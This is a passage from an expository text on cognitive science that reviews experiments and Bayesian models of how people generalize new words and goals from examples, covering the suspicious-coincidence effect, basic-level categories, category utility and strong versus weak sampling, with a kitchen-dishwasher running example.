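Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, tested which of these differences mattered. They ran 12 online experiments with 50 adults in each, and preregistered ten of them. The experiments varied the timing of the examples, the order of the trials, whether trials of the same type came in blocks, and whether the single example and the set of three had the same made-up name. For each experiment they calculated Cohen's *d*, the difference between basic-level choices after one example and after three, in standard deviations. A positive value means that people interpreted the word more narrowly after three examples.

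| Trial order | Examples side by side | Examples in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Single examples first | 1.10 to 1.27 | 1.24 to 1.43 |
| Sets of three first | −0.04 to 0.02 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

Each cell gives the range across three experiments. When single examples came first, the narrowing was large whether people saw the three examples together or one at a time. When sets of three came first, the narrowing disappeared or reversed. Lewis and Frank thus reproduced both Xu and Tenenbaum's result and the reversal. A meta-analysis that added the earlier experiments found that trial order reliably changed the size of the effect, while timing, blocking and the choice of names did not. Timing mattered in combination with order, since the reversal appeared only when people saw sets of three first, with their members shown one at a time.

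Lewis and Frank explain this by proposing that people don't treat the trials as separate. Someone who sees three chili peppers and later a single chili pepper may treat the single one as a fourth example. The "one-example" trial would then test what people do after four examples, and four peppers of one kind are an even bigger coincidence than three. This fits the data, except that giving the single pepper a different name made no difference, when it should have led people to treat that trial as new. Lewis and Frank suggest that people may have paid little attention to the names because the task never required them to remember any.

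Trial order can't explain a difference between conditions if different people see each one. An online study with 511 participants, *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*… (Goldberg, Emberson and Treves, 2015), used this design. It found the suspicious-coincidence effect whether the three examples appeared together or in turn, and whether they were different or identical. The narrowing with identical examples does not conflict with Xu and Tenenbaum's control, because three identical pictures can stand for three peppers, whereas the children in the control watched the experimenter pick up the same pepper each time. Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments with children also gave one example to some children and three to others, so trial order can't explain their results either.

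### Number and timing as separate effects

Trial order explains why the narrowing vanished, but the timing of the examples still seems to matter. In the experiments by Spencer and colleagues that began with sets of three, people chose 17% and 11% of the basic-level matches when the examples appeared side by side, and 53% when they appeared one at a time. The number of examples and the order of the trials were the same, so neither can explain the difference.

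Lewis and Frank had asked whether timing changes the gap in generalization between one example and three. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, used their data to ask whether timing changes how broadly people generalize, regardless of that gap. To remove the effect of order, Caplan analysed the first block of trials separately, comparing people who began with one example to those who began with three, before either group had seen the other kind of trial.

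People generalized more broadly from one example than from three, and more broadly when examples appeared one at a time than when they appeared together. In Caplan's regression, having one example rather than three multiplied the odds of generalizing broadly by about 140 (a log-odds coefficient of 4.95), while seeing examples one at a time roughly tripled them (1.09). The interaction between number and timing was not significant, so the analysis found no evidence that people need to see the examples together to generalize more narrowly from three.

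In the second block, neither the number of examples nor their timing made a measurable difference, and people generalized narrowly throughout. Caplan thinks they had become used to the task. Lewis and Frank's explanation predicts much the same result, because by then people had seen four Dalmatians, counting one of them twice, whichever order they followed.

Timing affects other kinds of generalization too. Caplan describes experiments by Lawson in which three-year-olds learned that some animals had a property, then judged whether other animals had it. The children extended the property more widely when they saw the examples one at a time. The Bayesian model of word learning doesn't predict this effect, because it gives the same posterior for three Dalmatians however long the learner waits between them.

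### A model that builds one meaning at a time

Caplan proposes the Naive Generalization Model to explain both effects. In this model, learners build one meaning from the features they notice, rather than comparing a ready-made list of hypotheses. They then mostly keep that meaning unless a new example conflicts with it. Caplan designed the model this way because once an object disappears from view, learners have only their own mental record to work with.

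The model stores a meaning as a set of features, each with a weight between 0 and 1. When the learner first hears a word, it draws a weight for each feature of the object from a probability distribution. Features that mark the basic level get higher weights on average, which builds in a preference for that level without explaining it. If several objects are in view, the weights for each shared feature add up, to a maximum of 1. The learner applies the word to a new object if the weights of the stored features that the object lacks add up to less than a threshold.

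Caplan illustrates the calculation with a Dalmatian whose features have weights of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3. The same weights can be applied to a blue mug, with "blue" at 0.3, "mug-shaped" at 0.8 and "tableware" at 0.3. Suppose the learner rejects an object when the weights of its missing features add up to more than a threshold of 0.8. The learner accepts a white mug, which lacks only "blue" and so totals 0.3, but rejects a plate, which lacks both "blue" and "mug-shaped" and so totals 1.1.

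If the learner instead sees three blue mugs side by side, and draws the same weights for each, "blue" rises to 0.9. A white mug now exceeds the threshold, so the learner narrows the meaning to blue mugs without calculating probabilities or sizes. If the three mugs appear one at a time, the first sets "blue" at 0.3. The second and third have every stored feature, so they make the learner more confident in the meaning without changing it, and the learner still accepts white mugs.

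Caplan tried 1,024 combinations of the model's settings, simulating 1,000 participants with each. With every combination, the model generalized more narrowly from examples shown together than from examples shown one after another. When Caplan tuned the model on three of the seven conditions in Spencer and colleagues' experiments, its predictions for all seven differed from people's choices by about five percentage points on average. Nearly all the predictions fell within one standard deviation of the human averages, but this is an easy test because some of those standard deviations are around 40 points.

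The model fits Lewis and Frank's data less well. If later examples leave the meaning unchanged, three Dalmatians shown one at a time should have about the same effect as one. But Lewis and Frank's participants narrowed the word's meaning strongly when the examples were shown one at a time, provided the single-example trials came first. Caplan's own analysis of the first block also found that the number of examples mattered about as much when they were shown one at a time as when they were shown side by side. The model would fit better if each consistent example slightly strengthened the stored features, but the learner would then be accumulating evidence from repetition, which is much of what the Bayesian account proposes.

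A Bayesian learner with imperfect memory could explain some of the effect of timing. If people sometimes forget an example once it leaves the screen, three examples shown one at a time count as fewer than three. But then timing should matter only when there are several examples to remember. Caplan's estimate of the interaction between timing and number of examples does not support this prediction, though it is too imprecise to rule out a somewhat larger effect with three examples than with one. If a single picture that flashes on and off also leads people to generalize more broadly, neither forgetting examples nor failing to compare them can fully explain the effect.

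Another approach simulates attention and memory from moment to moment. *Learning Words in Space and Time* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2021) used one such model, a dynamic neural field, to reproduce both the narrowing and its reversal. The reversal is a less useful target for models, though, because Lewis and Frank found that it depended on the order of the trials as well as on timing.

### Children who know more categories

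The experiments on timing and trial order involved adults. The Bayesian model seems to predict a stronger suspicious-coincidence effect in children who know more categories, and Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015) tested this prediction in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*. A child with no idea of Labradors as a group can't conclude that a word means "Labradors", so seeing three Labradors should do little to narrow the word's meaning.

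The researchers repeated Xu and Tenenbaum's third experiment with 41 children and asked parents which categories their child knew among the study's 30 types of toy. Overall, the children generalized words more narrowly after three examples than after one, but the effect was less than half the size of the original. The researchers then split the children at the median knowledge score. Children with lower scores accepted 26% of the basic-level matches after one example and none after three, while those with higher scores showed no difference between one and three examples. This pattern was the opposite of the one predicted.

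Some children may have mistaken the three almost identical Labradors for the same toy. To rule this out, Jenkins and colleagues put coloured tape on two of the three and tested 23 more children, comparing them with the earlier one-example group. Children with lower scores again narrowed, from 26% to 6%. Those with higher scores went from 25% to 35%, not a significant change. Since adults do narrow, the researchers suggest that the effect weakens as young children learn more categories and returns by adulthood.

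To check the prediction itself, the researchers ran the Bayesian model with hypotheses based on what each child's parents had reported. Simulated children with higher knowledge scores showed much stronger narrowing, with an average correlation of 0.82. The model still did not match the real children when the researchers changed the strength of the basic-level preference, or when they replaced adults' similarity judgments with children's, which they collected by asking children to place similar toys close together on a table.

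These results count against the tested version of the model, but the evidence is weak. Splitting 41 children by knowledge and condition leaves about ten in each group, and the second experiment reused the one-example group from the first. The knowledge score also doesn't separate knowing a category from knowing its name. A child who already has the word "Labrador" may doubt that "fep" means the same thing, whereas a child who knows only "dog" has a narrow category with no name, which "fep" could supply.

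Xu and Tenenbaum describe how a Bayesian model could include the expectation that a new word will differ in meaning from known words, by lowering the prior for meanings those words already have. This is an incomplete answer because Mr. Frog speaks another language, so his words could well mean the same things as English ones. Jenkins and colleagues instead propose combining Bayesian inference with what children know about how words are built. Either account would have to explain why children with moderate knowledge stop narrowing a new word's meaning, while adults, who know far more names, still narrow it.

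### Other objects and other occasions

Dalmatians may also be an unusually favourable example. Caplan reports that in Wang and Trueswell's 2017 work, the gap between one example and three was about 50 percentage points when people could extend a word from Dalmatians to dogs. For goldfish and fish, or monarch butterflies and butterflies, the gap was as low as ten points or absent. Caplan links these differences to how typical the example is of its wider category.

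The size principle may explain this. If goldfish make up a large share of the fish a person expects to meet, seeing three goldfish is not much of a coincidence. But that explanation needs an independent measure of what people expect. Otherwise, a modeller could choose category sizes that produced whatever gap the experiment had found.

Children also usually hear a word on separate occasions, with different things around them each time. Wang and Trueswell's 2019 study examined whether children can discover narrow meanings when labelling events are spread out like this. According to Caplan, its data indicate that the competing objects in the test display notably affect what people appear to have learned. A percentage from the puppet game therefore partly reflects the choices on offer. The usual grid contains two more Dalmatians and two other dogs, which may lead people to think the difference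 between them matters. The examples also usually stay on screen, or keep reappearing, while people choose, so the game shows little about how long the learning lasts.

### Behaviour and mental process

Bayesian inference correctly describes the main pattern in people's behaviour. Several similar examples lead people to generalize more narrowly than a single example does, and varied examples lead them to generalize more broadly. Both adults and young children show this pattern, and several laboratories have reproduced it. Children's responses when one toy was named three times rule out the explanation that they simply count how often the word and object occur together. Bayesian inference can also easily account for the effect of trial order if people carry examples over from one trial to the next.

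The model predicts amounts much less reliably. After one example, adults chose 76% of the basic-level matches in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment and 48% in the closest repetition by Spencer and colleagues, so the same priors can't fit both groups. The model also predicts that the preference for the smaller category grows exponentially with the number of examples, but none of these experiments tested this under conditions where such growth had a good chance of showing up. The model makes no predictions about timing, and its prediction about children's knowledge failed in the one set of experiments that tested it.

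Xu and Tenenbaum wanted to explain "in functional terms" how knowledge and inference guide generalization. They did not claim to describe the precise psychological process, or to settle whether people reach their choices by anything like Bayesian calculation. Caplan objects that a theory of learning should eventually describe that process, and that going through every hypothesis in turn would be too demanding for a real learner.

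The averages in these experiments don't show how individual participants generalized. When Spencer and colleagues showed one example alongside the grid, people chose 48% of the basic-level matches on average, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. That is close to the maximum of about 50 points for scores with this average, so the participants were probably divided. Some would have chosen nearly all of the other dogs, peppers and trucks and others almost none, and very few may have scored near the average.

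This weakens one argument for the full Bayesian model. Xu and Tenenbaum rejected the version that uses a single best hypothesis because it couldn't produce gradual generalization from one example. But that version gives everyone the same hypothesis. If each person instead adopted only one hypothesis, and the share of people adopting it matched its posterior probability, the group's averages would be exactly the same as if each person weighed all the hypotheses. In 2014, Bonawitz and colleagues described a related, simple procedure that approximates Bayesian inference, in which a learner keeps one hypothesis for a while and sometimes replaces it.

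Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking the same person to judge the other dogs after each new Dalmatian. Someone who weighs every hypothesis should become steadily less confident that a poodle is a fep. Someone who holds one hypothesis at a time should accept the poodle with about the same confidence until some point, then reject it. If the first Dalmatian fixed the meaning, as in Caplan's model, the later ones would not change the person's judgment of the poodle.

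## Where the default level comes from

A learner that has seen a single blue mug go into the dishwasher must rely mostly on its prior. Suppose that prior gives every possible set of the kitchen's 240 objects the same probability. The size principle favours the smallest set that fits the examples, which here contains only that mug. After three blue mugs, the most probable set contains exactly those three, so the learner leaves the fourth blue mug in the sink.

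Averaging over all the sets doesn't help either. Even with the size principle, this learner assigns another blue mug no higher a probability of belonging than a cookbook, so it needs a prior that favours some groupings over others.

Limiting the list to four sensible categories rules out many alternatives, but it doesn't settle the level of abstraction. If "blue mugs", "mugs", "tableware" and "all objects" each start at 0.25, seeing one blue mug raises the probability of "blue mugs" to 0.71, compared with 0.35 under the original priors, which favoured "mugs". The probability that a white mug belongs is 0.29 with equal priors and 0.65 with the original ones. After three blue mugs, the probabilities of "blue mugs" are close, at 0.96 with equal priors and 0.84 with the original ones.

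The preference for "mugs" in the original kitchen priors was an assumption, and Xu and Tenenbaum chose the size of their basic-level boost to fit adults' answers. Neither the assumption nor the fitted boost explains why people would favour the middle level.

### Rosch's experiments

The usual explanation starts from a psychology paper, *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976), which argued that certain features of real things tend to occur together. Creatures with feathers usually have wings too, and people can usually sit on things that look like chairs. When a category matches one of these clusters of features, people can infer a lot about a thing from knowing it belongs to the category. Rosch and her colleagues proposed that the basic level is the broadest one at which categories are still this informative, and they looked for it in three-level hierarchies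 such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair.

In one experiment, 200 students listed the attributes of 90 named things, with 20 students for each. An attribute counted if at least six of the 20 listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists. Another 200 students described the muscle movements they would make when using each thing. A movement counted if at least four students put it at the same point in the same activity. The table gives the average number of attributes and movements that people listed in common.

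| Group | Attributes: broad | Attributes: middle | Attributes: narrow | Movements: broad | Movements: middle | Movements: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Tools | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
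| Vehicles | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

Both counts jump from the broad level to the middle level. Below the middle level, people added few attributes, except for vehicles. They added essentially no movements, because people sit on a kitchen chair much as they sit on any other chair. To check whether the imagined movements were realistic, the researchers had a class watch people sit on a chair, eat grapes, put on a sock and hammer a nail. For three of the four actions, the observers reported every movement the earlier students had imagined.

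For three groups of living things, however, the students' basic level was one step higher than the anthropological evidence had suggested. The researchers had expected trout and oak to be basic, but students listed almost as many attributes for fish and trees in general as for trout and oak.

To compare shapes, the researchers traced outlines from photographs, scaled them to the same size and measured how much they overlapped. In 15 of 16 comparisons, outlines overlapped more within a basic category (two shirts) than across the broader one (a shirt and a shoe). The researchers also drew averages of pairs of outlines. Students named 78% of the averages correctly when both objects came from the same basic category. When the objects came from different basic categories, and neither was recognizable on its own, students identified the broader category no better than chance.

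Students also named pictures of 54 objects and used the basic-level name at least 98% of the time. They did this even when the packet contained both a folk guitar and a classical guitar, which the name "guitar" doesn't distinguish. They knew the other names, since in a follow-up they made no errors with the broader ones and few with the narrower ones. The preference is therefore a habit that persists even when a narrower name would be more informative.

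Memory also seems to shift towards the basic level. Pansky and Koriat (2004), in *The Basic-Level Convergence Effect in Memory Distortions*, gave people stories containing either narrow terms such as "sports car" or broad ones such as "vehicle". Both kinds of terms tended to be remembered as basic-level terms that people had not read. If memory for demonstrations works like memory for stories, someone who watched three blue mugs go in last week may recall just three mugs. That would weaken the evidence for "blue mugs" and might partly explain why Spencer and colleagues and Caplan found broader generalization when examples appeared one at a time.

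### Category utility

Rosch and colleagues described basic categories as those with the highest total cue validity. The cue validity of wings for birds is the probability that something with wings is a bird. Corter and Gluck (1992) point out in *Explaining Basic Categories* that this probability can never fall as a category gets broader, since every bird is also an animal. The reverse probability, that a bird has wings, has the opposite fault of generally favouring the narrowest category, so a good measure has to balance the two.

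Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, had developed such a measure, called category utility. It represents how much better someone can guess an object's features after learning its category. Suppose 30% of objects have a handle, and a person who knows only this guesses "handle" 30% of the time. The chance of guessing "handle" and being right is 0.3 squared. Learning the category replaces the overall frequency with the frequency inside the category. Category utility adds up the improvement over all the features and multiplies it by how often the category comes up:

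$$CU(c) = P(c)\sum_k \left[P(f_k \mid c)^2 - P(f_k)^2\right]$$

Here *P*(*c*) is the share of objects in category *c*, *P*(*f*<sub>k</sub>) is the share of all objects with feature *k*, and *P*(*f*<sub>k</sub> | *c*) is the share of objects in *c* with that feature.

Suppose the kitchen's 12 mugs have five features that nothing else there has, such as a handle and a shape suited to hot drinks. People use all the tableware, and nothing else, at meals. Thirty of the 240 objects are blue. Eight of those are tableware, and four of the eight are mugs.

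| | All objects | Blue mugs | Mugs | Tableware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the kitchen | 1 | 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Share with each mug feature | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Share in use at meals | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share that is blue | 0.125 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Category utility | 0 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

For "mugs", the sum in brackets is 4.99 from the five mug features, 0.94 from use at meals and 0.10 from colour. Multiplying the total by 0.05 gives 0.30. "Blue mugs" allows slightly better guesses, but it covers a third as many objects. "Tableware" covers five times as many objects as "mugs" but reveals little beyond their use at meals.

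The result depends on which features are listed and which objects are present. With four mug features instead of five, "tableware" wins 0.27 to 0.25. On a shelf that holds only the 12 mugs, you learn nothing from being told that an object is a mug, so "mugs" scores zero, while "blue mugs" scores 0.30.

Corter and Gluck found the same dependence in real data, using feature lists for three of Rosch's groups (fruit, furniture and musical instruments). When they scored each group on its own, all nine basic categories scored higher than the narrower ones. The basic categories were also guaranteed to beat the broad category, which scored zero because it was the whole context. When Corter and Gluck added an imaginary contrasting group with entirely different features, only five of the nine still scored highest, and "fruit" beat "apple", "peach" and "grapes". When the contrasting group shared two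 of fruit's features, "apple" and "peach" scored highest again.

Murphy and Smith (1982) provided cleaner evidence by using drawings of invented tools, which nobody had names for beforehand. They taught people categories of the drawings at three levels, then timed how quickly people could verify that a drawing belonged to a category. People were fastest at the middle level. Under Corter and Gluck's coding of the drawings, that level also has the highest category utility, at 0.47 compared with 0.30 for the narrow level and 0.31 for the broad one. The way features cluster can therefore produce a preferred level even without familiar names. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) builds on category utility and proposes that people learn the categories that share the most information with the features of what they experience.

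Category utility ranks categories by how well they help someone predict features. A learner also needs a prior over how often people's goals fall at each level, which category utility doesn't provide. The two could be related, since things with similar shapes and uses often need similar treatment, but nobody in this line of work measured how often that is true.

### Experts and other cultures

One of Rosch and colleagues' participants, a former aeroplane mechanic, could list far more attributes of planes than other people, and he pictured them from underneath, with their engines. Different types of plane were much more distinct to him than to the students.

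Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, followed this up with dog experts and bird experts, who all had at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices about the other group's animals. Participants listed features of familiar animals. For animals outside their specialty, they added many more features at the level of "dog" or "bird" than at the level of "beagle" or "robin". For animals they specialized in, they added almost as many features at the narrower level as at the broader one.

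Experts also used narrower names within their speciality. Outside it, they used the narrow name for 21% of the pictures, but bird experts used it for 74% of the birds and dog experts for 40% of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor's explanation for the difference between the two groups is that birdwatchers practise telling species apart quickly, whereas dog experts mostly handle, train or breed one or two breeds. The default level may therefore depend less on experience with a kind of object than on which distinctions a person's activities require.

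Bird experts took 635 milliseconds to confirm a bird's species and 616 to confirm that it was a bird, a negligible difference. The same people took 731 milliseconds to confirm a dog's breed and 638 to confirm that it was a dog. Tanaka and Taylor think expertise makes the narrow level easier to use, rather than creating a new basic level. Even to a breeder, dogs of different breeds still look more like one another than like birds, so "dog" remains basic by Rosch's tests of shape.

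The default level also differs between cultures. Tanaka and Taylor cite work by Dougherty and by Stross on the Tzeltal Maya, who usually identify plants at the level of "oak" rather than "tree", and whose children learn the narrower names first. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that this suits a farming society.

A learner needs the demonstrator's prior, which may differ from its own. If a café owner puts an espresso cup in the machine, the learner should perhaps give the category "espresso cups" more weight than if a dinner guest did the same.

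### Is the preference weaker in children?

Rosch and colleagues thought that children learn basic categories first. They showed three-year-olds sets of three pictures and asked for the two that were the same kind of thing. When two of the pictures showed cats and the other a car, for example, the children were right 99% of the time. When the pair was a cat and a dog, they were right only 55% of the time, although four-year-olds reached 96%. In another task, 30 three-year-olds gave 270 names for pictures, and all but one were at the basic level, even when the names were wrong. For instance, the children often called grapes blueberries.

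But in Xu and Tenenbaum's word-learning experiments, children showed much less sign of a basic-level default than adults did. After one example, three- and four-year-olds chose about half as many basic-level matches as adults.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks test different abilities. A child who can pair two cats has a category of cats, but Rosch and colleagues did not test narrower sorting or make children choose between it and basic-level matching. A child who calls a poodle "dog" may be repeating what adults call it. Neither ability implies that a child who hears a new word for one dog will expect it to cover all dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum describe the claim that children prefer basic-level meanings for new words as controversial.

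The gap between children and adults may be partly due to the task. But if it is real, adults must have learned part of their default from experience, perhaps by hearing thousands of words whose meanings mostly fall at the middle level.

### Names from vision-language models

Models that learn from human descriptions of pictures might pick up the same habit. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested two small open models that take images and text, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo. They gave each model 28,250 photographs, 50 for each of 565 basic categories, and asked it to describe the main subject in as few words as possible. Llama's answers contained the basic-level name 60% of the time and Molmo's 52%.

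The researchers then prompted the models to name the relevant kind of expert and answer as one. The figures fell to 54% and 49%, which Sawyer and colleagues compare to the shift in human experts. But the drop is small, and it could also have come from the limit of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, since the models used some of these stating their expertise.

The scoring also doesn't separate the levels cleanly. It checked whether an answer contained the category's word, so "kitchen chair" would count as basic for a picture of a chair. An answer without the word counted as broader or narrower, even if it was a synonym or a mistake. The 60% is therefore not comparable with the 98% for Rosch's students, and it is weak evidence about larger, more recent models. Choosing the word "mug" for a picture is also much easier than deciding what someone who is washing a mug wants done with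 the rest of the dishes.

### Do actions have a basic level?

Goals involve actions, so the levels of actions may matter more than the levels of objects. Actions also form nested categories. Washing dishes by hand is a kind of washing dishes, which is a kind of cleaning. Rifkin (1985), in *Evidence of a basic level in event taxonomies*, built nine such hierarchies from people's answers and asked people to list attributes at each level. As with objects, they listed significantly more attributes for the middle level than for the broad one, but not significantly more for the narrow level than for the middle one.

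Later experiments on routine social events gave partly similar results. People listed many more component actions for middle-level events than for the broadest ones, and they were fastest to recognize an action as part of an event when the event was named at the middle level. They also mostly chose middle-level names for short stories about the events. But when they judged how similar the stories were, the broadest categories were the most distinct from one another, the opposite of what happens with objects. The basic level therefore seems less sharply defined and less stable for events than for objects.

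The default level can also vary between languages. *Specificity at the basic level in event taxonomies* describes how Maniq, a language of southern Thailand, has basic-level verbs that make very fine distinctions between kinds of eating and drinking. People in every culture eat and drink, so the importance of an activity to a culture can't fully explain the difference.

These studies concern how broad a category of action is. In the 1980s, the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner addressed a different question, where a goal sits in the chain of means and ends, with their theory of action identification. They proposed that people tend to think of what they are doing in terms of its purpose, if they have such a description, and turn to the mechanics when the action becomes difficult. Someone loading a dishwasher may think of herself as tidying the kitchen until a large pan won't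 fit, and then as getting a pan into a rack. If that is right, the default level on this chain isn't fixed, and a learner would have to consider how practised the demonstrator is and how well the action is going.

### Learning which level to expect

A learner can also get its prior from experience with other goals. The philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed this kind of inference in the 1950s, using bags of marbles. Suppose someone draws several marbles from each of three bags and gets only black from the first, only white from the second and only green from the third. If the first marble from a new bag is red, it's reasonable to expect the rest to be red too. None of the earlier marbles were red, but they supported the overhypothesis that each bag contains a single colour.

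Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum showed in 2007 how a hierarchical Bayesian model can learn overhypotheses. In a hierarchical model, the learner is uncertain about the prior itself, and updates its beliefs about the prior along with its beliefs about the case at hand. A simple version for levels of abstraction uses counts. The learner gives each level *j* a starting weight *a*<sub>j</sub> and adds *n*<sub>j</sub>, the number of this person's earlier goals that turned out to be at that level:

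$$p(\text{level } j) = \frac{a_j + n_j}{\sum_i (a_i + n_i)}$$

Starting weights of 1, 5, 3 and 1 reproduce the original kitchen priors. Suppose the demonstrator has already given the learner ten other jobs and later clarified what each involved. Eight were narrow (only the guest towels, only the stemmed glasses) and two were at the middle level. The priors become 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. After one demonstration with a blue mug, "blue mugs" has a posterior of 0.78 instead of 0.35, even though the learner had never seen this person handle mugs before.

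The larger the starting weights, the more slowly the prior changes. If they were ten times as large, the same ten jobs would raise "blue mugs" only to 0.48. The learner can estimate the right size for the weights from other people. Small weights are appropriate if each person keeps to one level but the level differs between people, as with the bags of marbles, because the learner can then infer a lot from a few jobs. If everybody's goals are a similar mixture of levels, large weights are better, because the mix in one person's last ten jobs varies mostly by chance.

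Overhypotheses can also specify which features matter. Xu and Tenenbaum cite a 1988 study by Landau, Smith and Jones in which two-year-olds extended new names to objects of the same shape, rather than to ones of the same size, texture or colour. A child who has noticed that objects with the same name usually have the same shape has reason to ignore a new object's colour. Xu and Tenenbaum mention another explanation, in which children have learned to pay more attention to shape. Children would make the same choice under either explanation, so their choice doesn't show that they represent a general rule.

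A hierarchical model still needs initial assumptions. The count formula assumes that "narrow" means the same thing for towels as for mugs, and it starts with a list of levels. But the hierarchical model makes these assumptions less demanding, since the learner can begin with a rough expectation about levels and correct it with experience.

### The basic level as a default for goals

In 1958 the psychologist Roger Brown proposed that people call a thing by whichever name is functionally most important. Lake, in *Taxonomic organization and the basic level*, asks what makes a name useful when there is no obvious immediate use for it. The basic level is a good answer because a name like "mug" conveys many features that might matter later. But a demonstration almost always shows a use. Once the learner can see that someone is washing things, the relevant features are whether an object is dirty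 and whether it is dishwasher-safe. Mugs and plates are alike in both respects, even though people pick them up differently and easily tell them apart.

Context changes how people categorize objects. Tanaka and Taylor cite experiments by Murphy and Wisniewski in which people identified objects in a suitable scene as quickly at the broad level as at the basic level. People tend to categorize unusual objects more narrowly, and they confirm that a penguin is a penguin faster than that it's a bird. A mug in a sink full of plates may therefore bring "tableware" to mind, while a German beer stein may suggest a category of its own.

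A learner can put such knowledge into its prior. For example, if it knows the activity is loading a dishwasher, it might assign 0.05 to "blue mugs", 0.2 to "mugs", 0.7 to "tableware" and 0.05 to "all objects". After one blue mug, the chance that a plate belongs is then 0.29, compared with 0.08 under the original priors. If the demonstrator is instead packing a gift for someone who collects blue mugs, the learner should put most of its prior weight on "blue mugs".

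The basic level is most useful as a default when the learner recognizes the object but can't tell what the person is trying to do with it. Even then, the evidence for it comes mostly from naming, sorting and feature lists, and the results on events are weaker. Its influence also fades quickly under strong sampling. The dishwasher priors give "tableware" 14 times the weight of "blue mugs", yet after three blue mugs the posterior probability of "blue mugs" is 0.87.

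## How the choice of examples changes what they show

Three blue mugs can outweigh a strong prior only if the demonstrator picked them from the things her goal covers. Suppose instead that a visitor who doesn't know what belongs in the dishwasher hands her objects one at a time, and she either loads each one or puts it aside. If the first three happen to be blue mugs, she loads them whether she wants to wash blue mugs, all mugs or everything in the kitchen. The objects are all blue mugs because of what the visitor chose, so their similarity is no evidence about her goal.

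When she picks the objects from her goal's extension, psychologists call it strong sampling. When someone picks objects without regard to the goal, and the learner then finds out whether each one belongs, they call it weak sampling. For *n* examples and a hypothesis *h* that covers them all, the likelihoods are

$$p_{\text{strong}}(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{weak}}(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

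The strong likelihood is the size principle again. In the weak likelihood, *N* is the number of objects the visitor could have picked up. *N* is the same for every hypothesis that covers the examples, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. After three blue mugs, the four kitchen hypotheses keep their priors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A white mug has a 0.9 chance of belonging, compared with 0.16 under strong sampling, and a plate has a 0.4 chance, compared with less than 0.001.

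A learner who assumes weak sampling can still rule out hypotheses. For example, if the demonstrator puts a plate aside as not belonging, only "mugs" and "blue mugs" remain possible, with probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. The visitor's random choices will produce many such negative examples, but a demonstrator who picks only things that belong will produce none.

### A blend of the two

Many real examples fall somewhere in between. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012) imagine someone in Australia who drinks four beers, two of them the same brand, and finds that each is about 4.5% alcohol. If these were four independent draws from all beers, they would be good evidence that every beer is between 4% and 5%. But the second beer of the same brand adds no new evidence, and Australian bars tend to stock similar beers, so a Belgian Duvel at 8.5% shouldn't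 be very surprising.

Their model gives each example a probability θ of being a strong sample and a probability 1 − θ of being a weak one:

$$p(x \mid h, \theta) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-\theta}{N} + \dfrac{\theta}{|h|} & \text{if } h \text{ covers } x \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Setting θ to 0 gives weak sampling, and 1 gives strong sampling. The table shows the posteriors after three blue mugs, with all 240 objects available.

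| Hypothesis | θ = 0 (weak) | θ = 0.02 | θ = 0.2 | θ = 1 (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue mugs | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Mugs | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Tableware | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| All objects | 0.10 | 0.04 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

With θ at 0.2, the learner treats most examples as uninformative, yet its conclusions are close to those under strong sampling. If the goal is "blue mugs", a demonstrator picking from the blue mugs is 60 times as likely to choose a particular one as someone picking at random from the whole kitchen, so even a small chance of strong sampling has a large effect on what the learner infers.

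Navarro and colleagues suggest thinking of the blend as a discount, in which *n* examples count as only θ*n*. This is a poor approximation in the kitchen example. Three mugs would count as 0.6 of a mug, and "blue mugs" would get a probability of 0.23 instead of 0.79. The approximation is better when each hypothesis covers a fairly large share of the possibilities, as in their experiments.

Those experiments estimated θ for individual people. One set of judgments isn't enough to do this, because someone who expects narrow categories can give the same answers as someone who assumes strong sampling. Only the second person becomes more selective as further examples arrive within the same range, so the researchers tested people repeatedly. They showed 22 students a growing set of examples, such as temperatures at which a bacterium can survive, and asked about 24 other values after each addition.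 Additional examples that left the range unchanged lowered the students' ratings of values outside it by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. Some students did not narrow their judgments at all, a few narrowed them as much as strong sampling predicts, and most estimates of θ were modest.

A second experiment tested whether a story about the source of the examples would change θ. Of 20 people playing explorers in the tropics, eight read that a local guide had given them good food to try, which implies strong sampling, and 12 read that they had gathered the food more or less at random. The story had no detectable effect, but an experiment this small could have missed a moderate one. Navarro and colleagues also suspect that the hint was too subtle.

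The exact value of θ matters a great deal with three demonstrations but stops mattering over many. Any learner with θ above zero eventually reaches the same conclusions as one who assumes strong sampling.

### When a teacher picks the examples

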